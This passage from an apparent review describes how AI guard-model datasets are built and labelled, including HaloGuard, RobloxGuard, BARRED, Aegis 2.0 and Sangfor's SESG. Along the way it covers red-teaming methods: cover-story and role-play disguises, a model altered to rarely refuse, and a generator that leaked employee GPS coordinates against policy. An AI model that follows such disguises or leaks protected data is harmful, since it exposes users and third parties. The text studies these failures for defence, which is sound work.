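Before testing starts, the team writes a taxonomy and agrees on what counts as a violation. The taxonomy lists eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Graders then score each conversation twice.

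They assess the user's request before reading the model's response, because the response can make a bad request look innocent or an innocent one look malicious. They also judge the request by what it would achieve and disregard cover stories, such as a fictional setting or a claim to be a professional tester.

Next, graders score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target. Graders score the whole conversation, because an attacker can ask for a tool in several harmless-looking parts.

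The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. Working code for a vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity failure if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. The team also writes four versions of each topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

The separate score for the request is the kind of label that AILuminate's standard lacks and that a guard screening only requests needs.

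In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse, using a judge model to identify violations. The violation rate was 44% for the worst model, which was openly available, and under 16% for each of the closed models. The best two models were under 1%. The test measured only harmful compliance, so it doesn't show whether those two also refused requests from defenders. Oathout and colleagues say that most people who ask for this kind of help are legitimate, which is plausible, but they give no figures.

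Wrongful refusals now also count in some comparisons between models. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. By design, it leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles cases on which experts would disagree.

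### Training on matched requests

In *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), Scale AI trained one of NVIDIA's open chatbots on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts built by its red team. It tested the model on FORTRESS, its own benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. The risk score fell from 25.8 to 20.8 without additional refusals. Further training, this time on machine-generated tasks, reduced the score to 15.3, but the refusal rate on the look-alikes rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, or about 22 more wrongful refusals in 500.

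Scale AI used matched requests differently in a test of profiling, in which a model sorts people by guessed traits such as religion. Each of 260 profiling requests had a "lawful twin", the same task without the profiling. Training raised another NVIDIA model's refusal rate on the profiling requests from 8% to 59%, and the model still completed 99.8% of the twins.

These are the developer's own results, and they concern chatbots, not guard models. Scale AI does not report results for a version trained without the borderline prompts, so other features of the training may explain the improvement. Removing the profiling from a request also makes the harmless twin fairly easy to recognise, although the test included legitimate tasks that only looked like profiling.

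### HaloGuard: a harmless mirror for each harm

HaloGuard, released in July 2026, applies paired counterfactuals on a much larger scale. Of the 46 files in its constitution, 29 describe kinds of harm and the harmless requests closest to them, and the other 17 describe ordinary harmless subjects such as cooking and programming. The files contain 2,940 subcategories, of which 524 belong to the ordinary subjects. The remaining 2,416 include both harmful subcategories and their harmless neighbours.

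Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests a classifier would most easily confuse with it. The entry on accelerants, for example, includes "pour pattern" among the shared words, and requests about fire investigation reports, forensic science and lighting campfires among those likely to be confused with it.

Every harmful subcategory also has a benign mirror, which keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. Each mirror takes one of nine approaches, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic, and names four to six real laws, cases, organisations or events. A search-based check during development found errors in about 3% of these references.

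A model then writes a harmful request and a harmless partner in a single step, following the style of an existing prompt. The developers add disguises such as role-play to both requests, so that the disguise doesn't reveal the label. They also keep each pair, with all its variations and translations, in the same part of the dataset. If the harmful request were in the training set and its partner in the test set, the classifier might succeed by remembering the topic.

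| Type of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, close to a particular harm | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |
| **Total** | **1,259,451** | **100%** |

The total includes many versions of the same ideas, because the developers translated requests from English into 46 other languages and changed their format. The records used for training and evaluation include 469,859 in English, or about 160 per subcategory.

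A translation mistake provides some of the best evidence for balancing harmful and harmless examples. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful requests. The classifier then learned to associate unfamiliar scripts with danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. It was using the script as a shortcut, just as a classifier might use the word "accelerant". The developers then translated the harmless counterparts too, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

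### HaloGuard's results

The developers tested two models, one with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and one with 4 billion. They averaged their results over seven English benchmarks and also used PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages.

| Measure | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, seven benchmarks | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| False-positive rate, seven benchmarks | 4.3% | 3.5% |
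| False-positive rate, PolyGuardPrompts in English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| False-positive rate, PolyGuardPrompts in Indian languages | 68.5% | 60.7% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives a false-positive rate of 3.5% for the larger model in its summary, but one of its tables gives 4.7%, along with a lower rate of missed harm. If the rate is 3.5%, the extra size mainly reduces wrongful blocking, but if it is 4.7%, the extra size mainly helps catch more harm.

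The average F1 is still higher than that of any other open guard in the comparison, the best of which scored 87.0. But four of the seven benchmarks come from collections whose training prompts the developers used as style examples, so HaloGuard was already familiar with their style. On the other three, the small model averages 94.1 and the strongest competitor 90.9, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole lead.

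The developers also used XSTest material in training, so XSTest is no longer an independent test of whether HaloGuard blocks too much. The PolyGuardPrompts results suggest that it sometimes does, because even in English its false-positive rates there are about five times those on the main benchmarks.

The developers argue that most of HaloGuard's apparent misses, the prompts labelled harmful that it passed as safe, are not harmful. They reviewed 1,420 of its errors on English benchmarks against their constitution and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 731 cases, including 77% of the apparent misses. One of these mislabelled prompts was "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting such labels reduced the small model's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%.

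Some of the examples are convincing, and the reviewers upheld 97% of the classifier's false positives as real errors, so they didn't simply side with it. However, the constitution is the developer's own policy, and a benchmark with a stricter policy could label a prompt differently without making a mistake. The review also covered only the cases where HaloGuard and the benchmark disagreed. If the benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful, HaloGuard must have wrongly flagged some of those prompts too, and those errors still count as successes. Because checking only a classifier's failures can raise its score but never lower it, this method can't establish that the corrected figures are conservative, as the developers call them.

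### What people contributed to HaloGuard

HaloGuard is often hard to place as an example of human expertise because the developers don't identify who wrote the constitution or whether subject experts reviewed it. They also don't specify whether people or models judged the 1,420 errors. The human work that they do describe is limited:

- They handcrafted some records for failures that the taxonomy didn't reach, such as harmless fiction that the classifier blocked.
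- They manually reviewed a small set of translations into Amharic, where an automated checker had rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones.
- They run weekly competitions in which outsiders try to defeat the guard, and they retrain it on the successful attacks.

The effect of the pairs also remains unknown. The developers don't compare HaloGuard with a classifier trained without them, or with one trained on the same number of unpaired harmless examples. The number of subcategories, the realistic style or the quantity of data could have contributed as much to its scores. The tests of the harmless rules in Constitutional Classifiers come closer to isolating the effect, but don't fully do so.

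### Can a dataset have too many hard cases?

A dataset full of borderline cases is very different from the traffic a guard model will screen. In HaloGuard's corpus, 35% of the records are harmful and nearly half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In ordinary use, most requests are neither. Vidgen and colleagues went further in their third round, when they repeated each of the roughly 10,000 entries from the second round 100 times in the training data. By a rough calculation, the repeated entries made up about 60% of that classifier's training data.

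One result is a classifier that expects too much harm. If a guard trained on 35% harmful examples rates a request as 50% likely to be harmful, that may be correct for its training data. Now suppose that only 0.1% of real requests are harmful, and that harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as in training. The odds of harm become:

1 × (0.001 ÷ 0.999) ÷ (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 0.0019

The true probability is about 0.19%, or one in 540. A developer can correct for this without new data by raising the threshold for blocking.

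Raising the threshold doesn't help if the classifier has rarely seen ordinary requests and gives some of them higher scores than real threats. HaloGuard's developers therefore distinguish between two kinds of false positive. A guard may block a legitimate request because it resembles a particular harm, and borderline examples address this error. It may also block an everyday request because of an odd format or an aggressive tone, which the 17 files on ordinary subjects address.

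Too much harmless data can also make a classifier miss harm. In one version of HaloGuard's corpus, translated harmless records grew to 65.6% of the total, and the classifier caught less harm in English. The developers then limited how many examples each language could contribute.

The final English data may contain too few ordinary harmless examples. The developers aimed for 30% in an English-only version, but the English part of the released corpus has 7.9%. Many of these aren't typical requests either, because the developers steered the generator towards ordinary subjects whose wording resembles harmful requests. A random sample of real harmless traffic would give a better estimate of how often the guard interrupts ordinary users, and developers could also use it to set the guard's threshold.

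## How accurate are the labels?

Borderline examples help a classifier only if they are labeled correctly, and they are the examples most likely to be mislabeled. A label is correct if it matches how careful human experts would apply the policy. Developers can keep the label they specified when generating a synthetic example, have a judge model label it, or have people label it. Most projects combine these methods.

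### Inheriting the label

Inheritance is free, because the program already stores the intended label with each example, but it works only if the generator follows its instructions.

Generators sometimes write harmless text when asked for harmful text, and sometimes the reverse. A model asked for a harmful request about cheque fraud may write a question about how banks spot forged cheques, which is on topic but breaks no rule. *BARRED*, by researchers at the company Plurai, gives an example of the opposite mistake. One of its rules forbids a customer service agent from disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. The program asked for a conversation that followed the rule, but the generator wrote one in which the agent gave out the coordinates of three named technicians. If that conversation had kept the label it was requested under, it would have trained a classifier to allow the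 disclosure.

Labeling mistakes are probably more common when developers ask for borderline cases, since a few words can change the correct label. Inherited labels are even less reliable for responses, because the response to a harmful request may be a harmless refusal.

### RobloxGuard: judges checked against experts

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the online games company Roblox built its guard model. Roblox used judge models to label responses. The company's policy has 25 categories, including some that most general taxonomies lack, such as soliciting donations and directing users to other platforms.

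One model used the policy document to write prompts intended to make a chatbot violate the policy. Three other models responded, including a version of Qwen altered to rarely refuse. Judge models, including Mistral Small and DeepSeek-R1, then checked each prompt and response against Roblox's rules and labeled whether the response was a violation. The results make up 45% of the guard's 384,233 training examples.

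| Model that responded | Prompt-response pairs | Judged to be violations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 53,840 | 44.9% |
| Mistral | 59,982 | 73.8% |
| Qwen, altered | 60,009 | 76.7% |
| **All three** | 173,831 | 65.9% |

Labels inherited from prompts can be wrong for many pairs. Every prompt here was meant to provoke a violation, so all 173,831 pairs would have inherited a harmful label. The judges marked 34% of them as harmless, including more than half of Llama's.

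The judges also make mistakes. The researchers calibrated them on a separate set of examples labelled by human experts, and compared them with GPT-4o. GPT-4o caught 90.36% of the violations (its recall) and wrongly flagged 9.34% of the harmless examples. The paper doesn't give these rates for the judges that labelled the training data, so GPT-4o's rates are only a rough guide to the quality of those labels.

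### What a 9% error rate does to the labels

For a judge with GPT-4o's error rates, the share of wrong labels depends on what fraction of the items are actually harmful.

| | 5,000 harmful, 5,000 harmless | 1,000 harmful, 9,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items labelled harmful | 4,518 | 904 |
| Harmful items labelled harmless | 482 | 96 |
| Harmless items labelled harmful | 467 | 841 |
| Harmless items labelled harmless | 4,533 | 8,159 |
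| **Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong** | 467 ÷ 4,985 = 9.4% | 841 ÷ 1,745 = 48.2% |
| **Share of "harmless" labels that are wrong** | 482 ÷ 5,015 = 9.6% | 96 ÷ 8,255 = 1.2% |

The judge mislabels about 9.5% of the items in both cases, close to the 8.57% error rate that reviewers found in NodeSyn's automated ratings. But when only a tenth of the items are harmful, nearly half of the "harmful" labels are wrong, because mislabeling a small percentage of the 9,000 harmless items produces almost as many wrong "harmful" labels as correct ones.

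Human reviewers should therefore concentrate on the rarer label. In the second case, reviewers who read all 1,745 items labelled "harmful" would find 841 of the 937 errors, compared with about 164 if they read 1,745 items chosen at random. In the balanced case, concentrating on one label doesn't help, so reviewers need another way to find the doubtful items, such as disagreement between judges.

About two-thirds of Roblox's synthetic pairs are labeled "harmful", so "harmless" is the rarer label there. If the judges had GPT-4o's error rates, the true share of violations would be about 70%, and around 20% of the "harmless" labels would be wrong, compared with 4% of the "harmful" ones. With the altered Qwen model's error rates, 34% of the "harmless" labels would be wrong. Roblox's reviewers would then do best to check the pairs labeled "harmless", since errors there train a guard model to let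 violations through.

This arithmetic assumes that error rates stay the same across datasets, which they may not. GPT-4o's F1 was 85.6% on the examples used for calibration but only 66.3% on RobloxGuard-Eval, the benchmark that the researchers built from attacks written by people. Three policy experts labelled each response in that benchmark, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed. The published rates imply that 31% of the calibration examples were harmful, the same share as in RobloxGuard-Eval, so a different balance of labels can't explain the gap. The instructions given to GPT-4o may have differed, or the examples may have been harder. Developers therefore need to measure a judge's accuracy on the kind of data it will label, with the instructions it will use.

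The guard clearly learned Roblox's policy from the synthetic data. Without these data, its F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. This drop is evidence of the pipeline's value, as Nandwana and colleagues say, but it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The version trained without synthetic data had no examples of Roblox's more unusual categories, so even fairly noisy labels could have produced a large improvement.

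### BARRED: making models argue about the label

*BARRED* uses judge models in a more elaborate way. The program chooses a label first, then asks a generator for a difficult example that fits it and a reason the label is right. An "advocate" model defends the label and never changes its position. Two judges assess the example separately. One tends to find that the rule's condition is met, and the other reads the rule strictly. If they don't both accept the label, they read the other models' arguments and decide again.

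The example passes if both judges accept the intended label in either round. Otherwise the generator receives their objections and rewrites the example to fit the label, which never changes. The program discards an example that keeps failing. In the GPS case, both judges rejected the conversation twice. The generator then wrote a version in which the agent refused to locate the technicians and gave the coordinates of two service centres instead, which is a good borderline example of permitted behaviour.

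To see how much the debate helped, the researchers compared it with two alternatives. In one, the examples kept their inherited labels unchecked. In the other, a single model criticised and revised its own work.

| How the training examples were checked | Accuracy on human test set | Accuracy on synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| No check | 58% | 65% |
| One model revising its own work | 53% | 65% |

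The classifiers trained without debate did little better than guessing on the human test set. Self-revision didn't help, and the researchers suggest that a model without an opponent tends to reinforce its first judgement.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the debate also rewrites the examples. On a task about checking an AI agent's plans, over 30% of 1,350 debates involved disagreement with the intended label or between the judges. The researchers wanted 1,000 examples for each task, so roughly a quarter of those debates presumably ended in rejection. Random errors in a quarter of the labels would not normally make a classifier perform little better than guessing. The errors may have clustered around the distinctions the test measured, or the rewriting may have improved the examples in other ways.

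A second weakness is that GPT-5-mini is the generator, the advocate and both judges. If two judges each accept 10% of bad examples and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1%, but if they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Giving the judges different instructions makes them less alike but can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

On a task about recognising health advice, a small classifier trained on BARRED's data matched the human labels 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5-mini when asked directly. This may be because it is easier to write an example that fits a given label than to judge an unfamiliar example.

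For training, the method needs only the task description and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. The four test collections contain 634 items from existing benchmarks or human annotators and 478 synthetic items that a person checked. The researchers would have overestimated their classifiers if they had tested only on the synthetic items. On the health task, the same small model scored 99% on those items, ten points higher than on the human ones. The method can save a developer from labelling thousands of training examples, but checking whether it worked still takes several hundred human labels.

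### Aegis 2.0: people label conversations, models label responses

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset labelled partly by people and partly by models. People labelled 29,048 of its 34,248 examples. Most of the prompts came from existing datasets, and most of the responses came from a model that often complied with harmful requests.

Twelve annotators labeled the examples, and each example received about three labels. Reviewers audited 10–15% of every batch, explained their corrections and held regular training sessions. Annotators could choose "Other" and describe a harm that the taxonomy lacked, which led to nine extra categories, including malware and fraud.

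To keep the task manageable, the annotators gave each conversation a single label, chosen by majority vote. The prompt inherited that label, and so did the response if the conversation was safe. The response in an unsafe conversation could still be a refusal, so a jury of three language models voted on whether the response was harmful.

Without the jury, every response in an unsafe conversation inherited the "unsafe" label, even if the response itself was safe. The resulting guard model's F1 for responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on one benchmark and from 0.789 to 0.521 on another. This is the same problem as in Roblox's data, except that here the inherited labels came from careful people.

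It is less clear how well the jury matches human judgement. The researchers chose its members and instructions by comparing the jury's labels with those of WildGuard, an existing guard model, on 2,000 examples. That comparison favours a jury that makes the same mistakes as WildGuard. Having people separately label a sample of responses would have been a better test, and much cheaper than having them label the whole dataset.

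The paper reports about 74% agreement among the annotators. *AEGIS* (2024), which describes the first version of the dataset, reports the same figure and the same number of annotators and batches, so the 74% may have been carried over from the earlier work.

### What does 74% agreement mean?

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people sometimes agree by chance. If two annotators each mark half of the items as harmful at random, they will agree on about 50% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

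κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These values mean the same in Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two annotators, which Ganguli and colleagues used.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people and a judge model assessed whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the people in 86.7% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 54%, since (0.867 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.71. Chance agreement would be at that level if each annotator found a violation in 36% of the responses (0.36² + 0.64² ≈ 0.54).

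The people agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, although 90 comparisons are too few to detect a difference of two percentage points.

Kappa for Aegis 2.0 depends on which labels the 74% agreement refers to, which the paper doesn't specify. The annotators' majority label was "unsafe" for 51.7% of the examples, "safe" for 35.1% and "needs caution" for 13.2%. If the 74% refers to these three labels, kappa is roughly 0.56. If it refers to unsafe versus everything else, kappa is about 0.48. If the annotators had to agree on the exact category of harm, kappa would be higher than both figures, because they would match by chance much less often.

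Kappa is especially useful when harm is rare. Two annotators who each flag 5% of items at random will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 92% would give a kappa of only 0.16. But a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators who have misunderstood the policy in the same way will also agree.

### Error or disagreement?

Low agreement can mean that annotators were careless, or that careful people see the same example differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this in *DICES Dataset*. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the US rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings for each conversation, compared with the usual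 three to five.

Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label still differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of cases. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%.

These figures don't show that the public is more tolerant of harm than experts are. The experts knew the company's policy better because their job included writing guidelines for raters, and the questions covered specialised matters such as whether the chatbot had endorsed a brand. Majority voting also labels a conversation "safe" even when 45% of raters consider it unsafe.

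When people disagree about whether a conversation is safe, a label from only three annotators depends heavily on who they are. If 40% of people would call an example unsafe, the chance that at least two of three random annotators do so is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. If instead everyone agrees that the example is safe but each annotator has a 10% chance of mislabeling it by mistake, the chance that the majority label is wrong is only 2.8%. A vote among three people therefore corrects occasional mistakes well, but when opinion is divided it produces a definite label that another three people might well reverse.

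Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed tasks. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, attempt this. They distinguish three causes of disagreement, each with a different remedy:

- Annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, for instance by rating a whole conversation when they should rate only the response. They need better training and checks.
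- The policy is unclear. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. Someone needs to clarify the wording.
- People hold different values. The developer needs to discuss whose view the policy should follow.

One method trains a small, readable model for each annotator to predict their labels from which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in the text. The predictions were over 80% accurate for labels produced by language models. Comparing these models can show that one annotator treats every mention of a weapon as unsafe while another does not. The comparison doesn't always show why they differ, because someone who misread the instructions and someone who objects to them may label the same examples in the same way. Asking the annotators about a few of those examples would often reveal the reason.

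### What a written rule can settle

A written rule settles disputes between annotators about what the policy says. For instance, AILuminate's rule that smoking isn't self-harm determines the label whatever annotators think of smoking. An annotator who understands the rule but rejects it is questioning the policy rather than making a labelling error.

There is some evidence that clearer rules help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the students and between the students and the models.

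None of these tasks concerned AI safety, and the students were the paper's authors. A model also helped write most of the instructions, which might have made them easier for models to follow. However, the results held for three studies with their original, more detailed instructions. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which models disagree. This is an efficient way to find unclear rules, as long as people also check a random sample of the other texts for errors the models share.

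A category can also hide a dispute by turning doubt into an ordinary label. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 could mark an unclear example "needs caution", and this was the majority label for 3,840 examples. NVIDIA's team counted these as safe when training its guard models. Counting them as unsafe would have raised the unsafe share of the human-labelled examples from 52% to 65%. That decision affects more labels than a judge with GPT-4o's error rates would get wrong. The team treats it as a choice for each product, since a games company may tolerate more dark humour than a business would.

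Later users of the data have resolved disagreements over labels in different ways. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) takes the majority label for each prompt but counts a tie as unsafe. Either convention is defensible, but under both, the classifier learns from the divided examples as if everyone had agreed on them.

BARRED's debates can hide a dispute in the same way. In one debate, about an explanation of how certain vaccine ingredients work, a judge first labeled the text health advice, then changed its label after reading the argument that advice has to recommend something. The example entered the training data as "not health advice". That is a sensible reading, but a company with a more cautious legal department might want the opposite label, and nobody responsible for that decision took part in the debate. HaloGuard's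 claim that many benchmark labels are wrong also depends on whose policy applies.

A developer can test whether a new rule has settled a dispute by giving the disputed examples to new annotators, who see the rule but don't discuss it with anyone. If they agree, the rule is clear enough to use. If annotators agree only after meeting with the project's leaders, they may be relying on explanations missing from the policy, and neither a judge model nor another team could reproduce their labels. If they still disagree but can explain the rule correctly, more precise wording may not help. The developer then has to choose a side, and should keep the individual votes with each example so that a customer with a different policy can choose the other.

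## What do people still do once the pipeline is running?

A finished dataset soon goes out of date. Users find new ways to phrase harmful requests, regulators add rules, and the classifier makes mistakes that nobody predicted. Even in a heavily automated pipeline, people keep several tasks:

- Sampling the output to estimate how much of it is wrong or repetitive.
- Resolving disputed labels.
- Confirming new threats, which means deciding whether an unfamiliar group of requests is harmful.
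- Revising the categories and rules when the policy or the traffic changes.
- Approving releases, by deciding whether a retrained classifier should replace the current one.

### Every item, a sample or only the exceptions

Suppose a model generates 4,000 examples, of which 200 have the wrong label. Two judge models disagree about 400 of the examples, including 120 of the mislabeled ones. The table compares three ways of reviewing the batch, assuming reviewers spend 30 seconds on each example and never make a mistake.

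| | Every item | Random sample | Exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples read | 4,000 | 300 | 400 |
| Time | 33 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Errors found | 200 | about 15 | 120 |
| Errors left | 0 | about 185 | 80 |
| What reviewers learn about the overall error rate | 5% exactly | 5%, give or take 2.5 points | at least 3% |

Reading the exceptions corrects about 36 errors an hour, compared with six for the other two methods. But it leaves uncorrected the 80 errors on which both judges agree. Reading a random 300 of the 3,600 undisputed examples would reveal about seven of these errors, enough to show that they exist.

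*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on historical documents, describes the most common form of exception review, in which a model labels every item with a confidence score and people see only the doubtful ones. The paper's own method instead sends people the items on which independent models disagree. *Backprompting* (2025) applies sparse human review to synthetic data for a guard model that detects health advice.

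### SESG: people at the start, models in the middle

At the Chinese security company Sangfor, people normally read none of the examples that its system generates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guard model. Sangfor's defenders, known as the blue team, used to label fresh examples for each new threat, retrain the model, inspect its failures and repeat. Now they confirm that a threat is real and write an evidence package for the models.

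The threat may be a new way of disguising familiar requests or a harmful subject that the guard has never learned. In either case, the package contains a description and at least 30 examples. The description for gambling covers coaching people to bet or cheat, and excludes research for regulators and attempts to discourage gambling. The models then carry out four steps:

1. Three language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually in Chinese and English. For a new subject, every harmless example is a hard negative on that subject. For a new disguise, the models rewrite requests from a pool of over 100,000 that the blue team has already labelled.
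2. A judge model checks each label against rules taken from the blue team's description. Faulty examples go back to the generator.
3. A program selects the examples from which the current classifier has most to learn.
4. The program trains a new classifier on the selected examples from every round so far. It deploys the classifier if F1 (out of 100) is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If F1 is below 90, the models generate new data. Otherwise the classifier gets extra training on its errors.

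If a threat fails twice, the blue team takes over.

### Finding harms outside the taxonomy

SESG also looks for harmful subjects that nobody has named yet. It converts each conversation into an embedding and calculates a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten training examples nearest to conversation x, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. If the ten similarities average 0.9, the novelty score is 0.1, and if they average 0.55, it is 0.45.

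The program scores each training example against the others and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of live traffic, or 10,000 conversations in a million, would exceed the threshold even if the traffic were just like the training data. The program groups these conversations by meaning and shows people only clusters of at least 30.

People have to judge each cluster because the score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. If a bank launches a new type of account, its customers' questions may form a cluster just as a wave of gambling requests would. The blue team decides whether each cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. Ming and colleagues keep a person at this step partly to make it harder for attackers to feed bad data into retraining.

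The score also misses some harms. A serious harm that appears only 20 times never reaches a reviewer, and a new harm described in familiar language may sit close to the training data. Training on a category also stops the score from flagging it. Once the training set includes gambling examples, real gambling requests look familiar even if the classifier still mislabels them.

Ming and colleagues don't report how many clusters the score raised or how many proved to be new harms. They say customers find most such gaps. One bank, for example, noticed that the guard was letting gambling requests through. The score is a sensible addition to customer reports, but no evidence yet shows that it could replace them.

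### Rebalancing towards the classifier's errors

SESG selects training examples by having the current classifier label each one eight times. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples. It then adds up to one easy example for every four hard ones under the label the classifier handles worse, and up to one for every two under the label it handles better.

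The original classifier caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard examples in that batch were harmful. The published totals imply 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. Adding easy examples equal to 25% of the hard harmful ones (380) and 50% of the hard harmless ones (280) brings the total to 2,740, of which 69% are harmful. If those two percentages were swapped, 77% would be harmful.

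Ming and colleagues tested the selection on two threats: gambling, where the original classifier missed too much, and role-play, where it blocked two-thirds of the harmless requests.

| Examples used for training | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | – | 52.4 | – | 84.1 |
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
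| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard examples, easy ones at reversed rates | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
| Hard examples, easy ones at SESG's rates | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

Reversing the rates lowered the score by 4.6 points on gambling but only 1.2 on role-play. The role-play score of 89.4 with only hard examples looks like a mistake, because the published detection and false-positive rates imply about 93.6. If so, dropping the easy examples would still have lowered the role-play score, but by about five points instead of nine.

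Training on SESG's selection did no better than training on the whole batch for role-play, and for gambling it did better by nine of 756 test cases. Its main benefit is that it used 32% to 44% fewer examples without a clear loss of accuracy. Every later round trains on the same examples again, so the saving recurs each time.

### How much human work did SESG save?

A round takes about 16 hours: two of human work, five to generate the examples, three to check and select them, and six to train the classifier. Two of the six rounds described in detail needed the extra training, which brought each to about 24 hours. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

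The 16–24 hours can fairly be compared with the 40–90 hours, because both ranges measure elapsed time. Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the manual hours were human labour, so there is no direct figure to compare with the two hours of human labour in the pipeline. Those two hours cover only confirming the threat and preparing the evidence. They exclude monitoring research papers and customer complaints for new threats, labelling the pool of requests, and release review, which the researchers mention only as something that now limits the pace of updates.

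Over two months, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats without a human taking over, whereas the blue team had previously handled three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language in which the generating models performed poorly. With only 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 68% to nearly 100%.

The largest improvement was on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, where F1 rose from 21.56 to 98.98. The test cases came from Sangfor's own traffic and excluded the examples in the evidence package. According to the paper, the harmful ones were requests that the guard had let through, and choosing them this way would make the starting score low. But the original classifier caught 97% of the harmful role-play cases, so this selection can't have been applied strictly to every threat.

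The final guard also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks that the team reproduced from other researchers' work, which is evidence that it learned more than the habits of Sangfor's customers. Those sets contain no harmless requests, so they can't be used to measure overblocking. In all these tests, the company and its academic partners were evaluating the company's own product. They have released the test sets, so other researchers can check the labels.

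### Whose rules does the system learn?

Sangfor's ten harm categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where the company operates. They include terrorism, pornography and discrimination, but also subversion of state power and damage to the country's reputation. One of the harmful test cases is a question about hot pot in Chongqing with the false premise that the city belongs to South Korea.

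Eight other guard models scored between 0 and 27 on the territorial claims. A guard whose policy allows factual mistakes about geography is right to pass these claims, though Ming and colleagues regard the low scores as a blind spot. The blue team is therefore applying a policy as well as checking a fact when it confirms a threat. SESG could learn to block legitimate political criticism just as quickly if its operator confirmed that as a threat category.

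*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming. One had received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at another company said their employer aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would notice only the worst.

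The interviews also show why release review is of little use unless the reviewers can delay the release. Red-teaming usually began after the software was complete, when fixing a serious flaw was expensive. One tester's boss hinted that the defenders should be allowed to win. In another project, after the testers had broken into the system behind a weather service, managers ordered them to stop.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

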